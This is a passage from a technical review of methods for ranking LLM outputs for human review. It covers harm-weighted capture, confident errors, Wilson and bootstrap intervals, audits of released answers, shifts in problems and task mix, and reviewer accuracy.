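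The researchers tested the ranking on 720 answers, half of them wrong, based on public questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They created the errors by altering correct answers in five ways, and they also chose the weights for repair and harm themselves. Ease of repair is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how clearly the evidence shows what needs correcting, and how close the correction is to being unique. The last column shows which errors the ranking sent to review in one run, with a review budget of 20%, or 144 answers.

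| Error type | Wrong answers | Ease of repair | Harm | Repairable | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered number | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 60 | 56 |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 0.81 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 0.42 | 2 | 32 | 13 |
| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 45 |
| Distorted scope | 60 | 0.09 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An error counts as repairable if a fixed rule can correct it from the benchmark's data. Exposure after repair is the fraction of all errors that remain after reviewers repair every repairable error in the queue. Harm-weighted exposure is the share of all harm in unreviewed answers, whether or not reviewers could repair the errors in the answers they review.

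The next table gives the main results, along with a smaller pilot in which an LLM supplied the risk score. Lower is better throughout.

| Test | Ranking | Errors unreviewed | Exposure after repair | Harm-weighted exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 answers | Risk | 0.605 | 0.881 | 0.549 |
| 720 answers | Risk × repair × harm | 0.600 | 0.716 | 0.668 |
| 200 answers | Risk | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.688 |
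| 200 answers | Risk × repair | 0.630 | 0.640 | 0.774 |
| 200 answers | Risk × repair × harm | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.643 |

In the main test, the share of errors left unreviewed was at or near 0.600 for both rankings, the lowest possible with 144 reviews. But the risk-only queue contained about 43 repairable errors, compared with about 102 in the other queue.

The new ranking increased repairs but also raised harm-weighted exposure by 0.119, because it placed errors that were easy to fix above errors that did more harm. Drawing 144 of the 360 errors at random would have left a harm-weighted exposure of 0.600 on average, so the new ranking selected errors that were less harmful than a random draw would have, even though harm was one of its factors.

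The benchmark builds in this conflict by giving wrong conclusions the highest harm weight and never counting them as repairable. A ranking based on perfect knowledge of the errors, with the most harmful first, would have an exposure after repair of 0.977, meaning reviewers could repair almost nothing in the queue. But in the pilot, adding harm to the ranking gave the lowest harm-weighted exposure of the three, so the formula does not necessarily produce the increase seen in the main test.

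Exposure after repair also does not count the harm reviewers prevent by withholding a wrong answer or passing it to an expert. In many organisations, a reviewer who spots a false conclusion can stop it from going out without knowing the right one. Harm-weighted exposure would then be the better measure, and the risk-only queue would have done best in the main test. Ease of repair belongs in the ranking when an answer has to go out, or when a rejected answer is nearly as harmful as a wrong one.

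An error rate of 50% is also unusual. Park and colleagues varied the rate and found that repairs improved at every level. At 5%, exposure after repair fell from 0.632 to 0.551, while the share of unreviewed errors was almost the same for both rankings.

### Harm in questions about medical images

Harm weights can also affect how many outputs an organisation can safely release. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied five models that answer questions about medical images. In one analysis, they sorted 41 question types into low, moderate and high harm, then computed the largest share of the workload that a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%. They weighted both the workload and the errors by harm.

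The columns of the table show the weights for low, moderate and high harm. P(True) is the model's own judgement of its answer, and BICR and InternalInspector are probes trained on internal activations.

| Dataset and score | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, BICR | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| SLAKE, P(True) | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| SLAKE, token likelihood | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
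| SLAKE, InternalInspector | 23.8% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
| SLAKE, token entropy | 22.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| GMAI-MMBench, token entropy | 10.9% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| GMAI-MMBench, BICR | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

The order of the scores hardly changed. The only swap was between token likelihood and InternalInspector on SLAKE, and their intervals overlap. But attainable coverage roughly halved on SLAKE and rose slightly on GMAI-MMBench. A hospital could have chosen the same score under any of these weights and still badly misjudged how much reading it would save.

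The datasets differ because the models find different questions hard in each. On SLAKE, the models answered 79% of low-harm questions correctly but only 43% of high-harm ones. On GMAI-MMBench, they answered 38% of low-harm questions and 50% of high-harm ones correctly. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of SLAKE but only 5.3% of the answers that would be accepted using BICR with equal weights. About 88% of high-harm questions would therefore go to review, compared with 65% of all questions, so sending low-confidence answers to review already gave high-harm questions some priority. With token entropy on GMAI-MMBench, high-harm questions made up a slightly larger share of accepted answers than of the dataset.

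The share of the workload that BICR accepts on SLAKE falls from 34.6% under equal weights to 19.9% under the steepest weights. About half of this drop occurs because few of the answers accepted under equal weights are high-harm, so the same answers make up only about 27.5% of the workload under the steepest weights. The other half comes from the higher weighted error rate among those answers, which requires a stricter threshold.

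Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose each threshold using the same answers on which they measured the error rate, so the figures are upper limits and do not guarantee performance on new questions. The study shows that the link between harm and confidence depends on the dataset, but it does not directly measure serious-error capture.

### Confident errors are a separate group

Confident errors and serious errors are different, though people often talk about them as if they were the same. Confidence describes the model's behaviour, whereas seriousness depends on what happens to the person who relies on the answer. In the running example, 15 of the 20 errors in A's most confident block are ordinary, and four of the ten serious errors are in B's least confident block.

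*Confidently Wrong* tested three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on numerical questions about company filings. For each wrong answer and a sample of the correct ones, the model answered the same question eight more times with some randomness. The original answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of the two datasets, 19% of Qwen's answers were both confident and wrong, compared with 14% of Gemma's and 5% of Llama's. Confident errors made up about 63% of Qwen's errors but only about an eighth of Llama's.

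The study compared four kinds of score. The first two use the model's output: its judgement of its own answer, and a classifier that combines this judgement with token probabilities. The other two are probes, one read just before the model starts to answer and one averaged over the answer. The table shows capture at a 20% budget on FinQA.

| Model | Errors counted | Self-judgement | Combined output scores | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
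|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | All | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3 8B | Confident | 23% | 25% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Confident | 7% | 11% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | All | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Confident | 22% | 22% | 34% | 33% |

For Llama, the methods differ more in how many confident errors they catch than in how many errors they catch overall. The combined output scores and the probe on the answer both catch 38% of all errors, but the probe catches more than twice as many confident errors. The probe read before the answer catches fewer errors overall than the combined output scores, but almost three times as many confident ones.

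The study gives 95% intervals for the gains measured over all errors, where the probe on the answer beat self-judgement by 7.5 percentage points for Qwen (3.4 to 11.6) and 12.0 for Gemma (7.6 to 16.6). It gives no intervals for the capture of confident errors. Those results use only half of the data, which leaves roughly 165 confident errors for Llama and a standard error of about three points per figure. The gap between 11% and 26% is therefore much larger than chance would explain, but the gap between the two probes is not. Other FinQA results also favour the probes. Among confident answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.15 higher than that of the best single output score for all three models, with every interval above zero.

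The evidence is much weaker on the smaller dataset, TAT-QA. Gains over self-judgement ranged from zero to seven points, with intervals of about 12 points either way. A probe trained on one dataset also worked poorly on the other, typically worse than the output scores. An organisation would therefore need checked answers from its own task to train a probe.

The study treats confident errors separately on the grounds that users and automated filters are more likely to let them through. This is plausible for answers that sound certain, but the experiment didn't test it. A user who sees one answer can't tell whether eight more attempts would have agreed. Repeated refusals, such as a claim that the filing doesn't contain the figure, make up 4% to 10% of the confident errors and probably mislead investors less than a wrong number would. Sign errors, which can turn a loss into a profit, make up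 another 11% or 12%. The study doesn't estimate the financial harm of either.

Gulati and Wunder consider a cheaper alternative to human review, in which the model solves each selected problem several more times and the majority answer replaces the original. This can't be expected to fix a confident error, which the model has already repeated in eight out of eight attempts, so human review is more important for those errors.

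### Who decides what is serious

Researchers have assigned severity in several ways, few of which involve the people who would suffer the harm. Khanmohammadi and colleagues drafted their harm levels with an LLM and reviewed the drafts themselves, without clinicians. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025) uses keyword rules to sort medical questions into categories, each with a severity weight. For example, a question that contains a drug name or dose goes in the medication category. The paper describes the categories as heuristic, not clinical labels.

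These two methods label the question, so staff can use the labels to order the queue before anyone knows which answers are wrong. But the harm also depends on the answer, so a wrong answer to a routine question may do more harm than a wrong answer to a question about medication.

The translation study labels the error instead. Three LLMs compared each translation with the original and a published English version. They labelled an error major if it materially changed the meaning, for instance by reversing a negation or omitting essential content, and minor if it was worth correcting but didn't mislead the reader about the main point. An error counted as major only if at least two of the three LLMs labelled it major. Labels like these are suitable for measuring serious-error capture, but they aren't available when the review queue is ordered, so the order has to depend on predicted severity.

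The three LLMs that identified the major errors also supplied the study's best score. Reviewing the 10% of translations that this score ranked riskiest caught 81.6% of the major errors in the labelled sample. This result could partly reflect the models' blind spots, since an error that all three overlook would be missing from both the review queue and the list of major errors. The author, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 translations himself, and the score was still the best of those tested.

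An error in a heavily weighted category can also affect a combined score less than an error in a lightly weighted one. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests LLMs that check cancer treatment recommendations and combines several rates into one safety score. The largest weight, 0.30, goes to approving a therapy that the evidence doesn't support. But each rate is a fraction of the cases in its own category, so the effect of a single error depends on the number of cases. If there were 300 unsupported therapies, each wrongly approved one would lower the score by 0.1 points out of 100. In a category with a weight of 0.10 and 30 cases, each error would lower it by 0.33 points. A manager who wants to rank outputs by harm needs a weight for each error and can't take it from a score like this.

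Conclusions can be quite sensitive to such choices. When Park and colleagues added 0.2 to both numbers behind ease of repair, their ranking lost its advantage, with an exposure after repair of 0.888 against 0.881 for ranking by risk alone. With random changes of up to 0.3, their ranking still did better 84.3% of the time. They did not vary the harm weights. If all errors in the main test had equal harm, the 0.119 increase in harm-weighted exposure would disappear, because the measure would then equal the share of errors left unreviewed, which was practically the same for both queues.

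A queue almost automatically looks good on a measure that uses the same weights as the queue itself. Park and colleagues report one such measure, which weights each unreviewed error by its harm and ease of repair. On this measure, their ranking beat the risk-only queue in all 3,000 random variations of the repair weights, even when it repaired fewer errors. They treat the measure as background because it shares its weights with the ranking.

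An organisation doesn't always need to agree on exact weights. If a vendor reports capture separately for serious and ordinary errors, the manager can work out the weight at which the preferred score changes, which is 7.7 for A and B. Colleagues who think a serious error is 10, 20 or 100 times as bad as an ordinary one would all choose B.

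## Measuring error capture when the queue is live

The capture figures so far come from samples in which somebody had checked every answer. A live queue may catch a different share of errors, because the samples were small, the work has changed since, or reviewers make mistakes. Staff may not notice, since nobody checks the answers outside the queue.

### Ten serious errors are too few

Score B catches four of the ten serious errors in the running example. Another 1,000 answers from the same system would contain different errors, and B might catch a larger or smaller share of them. A 95% Wilson interval shows how much the result could vary. If a score catches a fraction p̂ of n errors, the interval contains every true capture rate p for which

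(p̂ − p)² ≤ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / n.

The Wilson interval for serious-error capture is 17% to 69% for B and 2% to 40% for A, which catches one of the ten serious errors. The more familiar formula, p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would give A an impossible lower limit of −9%. Gulati and Wunder use Wilson intervals because the familiar formula is unreliable when there are few errors.

The margin of error is at most about 0.98/√n, where n is the number of serious errors, not answers. An estimate within 10 percentage points therefore requires about 96 serious errors. If 1% of answers contain one, somebody has to check about 9,600 answers. An estimate within five points would require four times as many.

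### Comparing two scores on the same answers

The manager mainly wants to know which score is better, and can test both on the same answers. A paired bootstrap then estimates how far chance could explain the difference:

1. Draw 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 checked ones, putting each back after drawing it. Some answers will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Use each score to pick 50 answers from this new set, and record the difference in capture.
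3. Repeat this many times (Gulati and Wunder use 2,000 draws). The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Gulati and Wunder draw wrong and correct answers separately, so every set has the same number of errors. Answers about the same document may share a mistake, so the analyst should draw whole documents. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* draws all the reading-comprehension questions about a story together.

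Pairing accounts for how much the two queues overlap. If all 20 errors that B catches in 50 reviews are among the 40 that A catches, the 95% interval for A's lead is about 12 to 28 percentage points. If the two scores catch entirely different errors, the interval is about 5 to 35 points. A's lead in total errors is fairly secure in both cases. For simplicity, these calculations keep the queues fixed instead of refilling them for each draw.

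B's lead in serious errors, four to one, could be due to chance. Suppose B also caught the one serious error that A caught, so that B caught three that A missed. If the scores were equally good, each of those three would be as likely to favour A as B, and all three would favour the same score a quarter of the time.

Gulati and Wunder's bootstrap also keeps the model's answers and the trained probe fixed, so its intervals don't show how much the result would change if they generated new answers or retrained the probe.

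### A random audit of the released answers

Once the queue is live, staff using score B read 50 answers and find 20 errors. As far as they know, the other 950 could contain anywhere from 0 to 950 errors, so the queue could have caught anywhere from 2% to 100% of all errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds of this kind for a model's accuracy. For this queue, the bounds on accuracy are 3% and 98%. Staff can't extrapolate from the queue either, because 40% of its answers are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers.

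To estimate capture, staff have to check a random sample of the released answers. Suppose they check 100 of the 950 and find eight errors. They would then estimate that review missed about 0.08 × 950 = 76 errors. Since review caught 20, the estimated capture is 20 / (20 + 76), or 21%. The Wilson interval for eight errors in 100 is 4.1% to 15.0%, which gives a range of 39 to 142 missed errors and a capture between 12% and 34%.

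Staff read the whole queue but only about a tenth of the rest. Dividing the 20 errors found in the queue by the 28 known errors gives a capture of 71%, but this wrongly assumes that staff checked both groups equally thoroughly. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, finds the same assumption in the simplest interval for recall, the equivalent of capture in document searches. The most accurate method he tested estimates a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each group, draws from these distributions many times and calculates recall for each draw. In the example, it would give a range similar to the one above.

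Webber also found that the interval is usually narrowest when most of the checked documents are ones the search did not retrieve. Checking more documents narrows the interval slowly at first. The usual rule that quadrupling the sample halves the interval applies only once the interval is well below 50 points wide.

The audit in the example takes 100 reviews, twice the staff's capacity for a batch. The staff could spread it out by setting aside five of the 50 reviews in each batch, which would give 100 audited answers after 20 batches. They would then miss about four errors per batch that they would otherwise have caught with score A, and fewer than two with score B. The loss is larger when the score is good because the reviews replaced by the audit would have found more errors.

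Serious errors are much harder to audit. B misses six of them among 950 answers, and a random audit of 100 of those answers has about an even chance of finding none. If it finds none, the 95% upper limit on missed serious errors is still 26, which would put B's serious-error capture at only 13%.

Lawyers face this problem in eDiscovery, the search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Vendors often describe a sample by its margin of error. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), this wrongly suggests that recall estimates based on the sample have the same margin. One popular sample size was 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls "an odd fixation". A sample of that size can estimate the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant to within two percentage points.

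Suppose a company uses score B on a million answers, reviews 50,000 and audits 2,399 of the rest. If errors are as common as in the running example, reviewers catch 4,000 serious errors and auditors find about 15. The company would estimate that review catches 40% of serious errors, with an interval from 29% to 53%, even though the audit is nominally accurate to two percentage points.

### Cheaper audits

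Staff can make an audit more precise by dividing the released answers into groups by confidence, sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by group size. Choi and colleagues point out that the confidence doesn't need to be calibrated for this, since staff use it only to group the answers.

With score B, a random audit of 100 answers estimates the number of missed errors with a standard error of about 26. Checking 35 answers from the second block, 41 from the third and 24 from the fourth would reduce this to about 20. A simple random audit would need almost 70% more answers to match that precision. This allocation gives more checks to blocks that are large or mix right and wrong answers, so staff need to know the rough error rates beforehand, perhaps from a pilot audit.

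Sampling by confidence group can give a worse accuracy estimate than simple random sampling if the checks are poorly allocated among the groups. Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when each confidence group supplied the same number of answers, and 2.5 when the numbers were proportional to group size. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because a few groups contained most of the answers, so too many of the checks went to the small groups.

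A second LLM could also judge the released answers. Choi and colleagues correct for its mistakes with the formula

accuracy = (k − f) / (s − f),

where k is the fraction of all answers the judge accepts, s the fraction of correct answers it accepts and f the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. People still have to check answers to estimate s and f. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and model would have needed fewer human checks than a simple random audit, even with unlimited free use of the judge. On MMMU-Pro, a similar set of questions with images, none would have.

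A judge can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be little help. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but an audit using it would have needed four times as many human checks as a direct one. In the running example, a judge that accepted every answer would be right on 92% of B's unreviewed answers but find none of the errors.

### When the model or the problems change

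An audit can show that error capture has fallen since the test, but staff may want to know in advance which changes are likely to lower it. Gulati and Wunder tested how a change of problem set affected their probes, which had caught more errors than self-judgement in all six original comparisons. They trained each probe on one set of mathematics problems and applied it to the other. The table gives the error-detection AUROCs.

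| Model and problems | Probe trained on the same set | Probe trained on the other set | Self-judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 |

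The probe's AUROC fell in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.27, and self-judgement was then better in five. For Llama on MATH, the transferred probe was not much better than chance.

When Gulati and Wunder switched to MATH problems, they also stored the models' weights at lower numerical precision and raised the reply limit from 2,048 tokens to 4,096. The experiment therefore can't show which change lowered the AUROC. Because it measures the loss in AUROC, it also doesn't show how many fewer errors the transferred probes would catch at a 5% budget.

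A much cruder detector, based on seven surface features of each answer such as its length and number of digits, transferred better, losing at most 0.03. On Llama's MATH answers it reached 0.771, well above both the transferred probe and self-judgement. But it was worse than self-judgement in four of the six cases, so its stability alone doesn't justify choosing it. Gulati and Wunder recommend retesting a probe after any change to the model, the data or the way the model generates answers, and using self-judgement when retesting isn't possible.

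### When the mix of tasks changes

Capture can also change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the model and the score behave exactly as before on each task. Suppose staff can review 20 outputs from a batch that may contain 100 summaries, two of them wrong, or 100 translations, 20 of them wrong, or both. Within each task, score D gives every wrong output lower confidence than every correct one, but it also gives every summary lower confidence than any translation. Score E gives its lowest value to half the wrong outputs in each task and the same higher value to all other outputs.

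| Batch | Errors | Caught with D | Caught with E (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Translations only | 20 | 20 | 11.1 |
| Both | 22 | 2 | 11.5 |

D is better on each task alone but much worse on the mixed batch, where all 20 reviews go to summaries. One remedy is to replace each confidence with its rank within its own task. The queue then takes ten answers from each task, and D catches 12 errors. It could have caught 20, but the ranks don't reflect that translations are ten times as likely to be wrong.

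*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* uses AUROC to look for such reversals in real scores. The researchers compared all 595 pairs of 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 saved answers by Stable LM 2 12B, an older open model. The answers came from four tasks: exam questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and trivia. On the half of the data held out for confirmation, one score beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of those pairs, the losing score would win under some mix of the tasks. Replacing the scores with ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals.

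Many of these reversals depend on how the researchers defined a correct answer. Under the original labels, a reading-comprehension answer was wrong unless it matched the stored answer exactly. Of 62 reversals in the first half of the data, 55 recurred in the second half under those labels, but only 13 recurred under all three definitions the researchers tried.

Reversals were rare in a second test, which used an image classifier's errors on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score was better on all four kinds of damage and stayed at least as good under every mix of them. When the researchers treated 15 specific types of damage separately, 14 comparisons had a consistent winner. In ten of those, the winner stayed at least as good under every mix; three were undecided, and one reversed by at least 0.05 AUROC.

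None of these results shows how many errors reviewers would catch. The researchers have not run their planned simulation of review budgets, and their smaller replication on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model also reports AUROC. One of the replication's four consistent winners lost by 0.037 on a roughly even mix of mathematics and trivia. Ranking within tasks reduced the deficit to 0.026, which could be due to chance.

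### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose each answer is a yes or a no, and a reviewer reaches the right one with probability a, whatever the model answered. Before review, the fraction of the queue that is correct is 1 − precision, where precision is the fraction of reviewed answers that are wrong. After review, it is a. With a review budget of b, the accuracy of the whole batch therefore rises by

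b × (precision − (1 − a)).

With 50 reviews and reviewers who are right 90% of the time, the example works out as follows:

| Score | Wrong answers in the queue | Corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| C (expected) | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

With score C, reviewers introduce as many errors as they correct. A still leads B by 20 errors, and would at any reviewer accuracy a, because changing a changes both results equally. The comparison between scores is valid as long as reviewers are equally accurate on both queues.

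Reviewer accuracy limits how many reviews are worth doing. With A, the next 150 answers contain 20 errors, and reviewing them would remove a net five errors. The 300 after that also contain 20 errors, but reviewing them would add a net ten. The formula is too pessimistic if reviewers rarely change correct answers, which is probably more common with long written answers than with yes-or-no answers.

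*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested the breakeven point with a classifier that used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. A second model estimated the risk of an error and sent 44% of the 1,208 test days to a simulated reviewer. Accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. The breakeven accuracy was 93.05%, the classifier's own accuracy on the days sent for review.

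That figure is slightly higher than the classifier's accuracy on all days, so the queue contained a smaller share of errors than a random selection would have. This happened because the system ranked days by expected cost, which makes accuracy a poor measure of the queue. Yu and colleagues set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 reviews and that of a false alarm at three, so a day that the classifier called safe went to review even when the risk of error was small.

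Review was also less valuable on the cost measure than it first appears. With a perfect reviewer, the system's daily cost was 0.567. With no reviewers, adjusting the classifier to predict warm water more readily gave a cost of 0.596. Chow's rule, using the classifier's own confidence, had a cost of 0.416, even though the second model had the higher error-detection AUROC (0.889 against 0.869).

The best way to choose days also depended on the review rate. At 5% and 10%, a model trained directly on the weather and river data had the lowest cost. Chow's rule was best at 15% and 20%, and selective classification, another confidence-based method, was best at 30% to 50%.

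The simulated reviewers were equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard days. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on the cases that confuse the model, and the queue is full of those. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions, for example by having a second person recheck some of them.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort the audit of released answers. With score B, about 8.4% of those answers are wrong. Auditors who are right 90% of the time would report about 16.7% as wrong, and most of those reports would be false alarms. The manager would conclude that B had missed 159 errors when it had missed 80, and would estimate capture at 12% instead of 20%. The formula that Choi and colleagues use for LLM judges can correct the estimate if the manager knows how often the auditors make each kind of mistake.

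### Choosing a score for a stated budget

A manager can combine these checks in the following order:

1. Fix the number of reviews per batch, and decide what counts as an error and as a serious error, before looking at any score.
2. Have people check a random sample of outputs from the same model, settings and mix of tasks as the live system. Choose the sample size by the number of serious errors it should contain.
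3. Fill the queue with each score at the planned budget, averaging over ties. Count all errors and serious errors separately, and compare both counts with random review and with the most that anyone could catch.
4. Calculate a paired interval for the difference between the best scores. If there are many candidates, choose on one half of the sample and measure capture on the other.
5. Repeat the comparison at the smallest and largest budgets that are likely, and with different proportions of each task.
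6. Measure how often reviewers are right, and stop the queue where they would spoil more answers than they correct.
7. Once the queue is live, reserve a few reviews in every batch for randomly chosen released answers, and use them to update the capture estimate.
8. Test the scores again when the model, its settings or the work changes.
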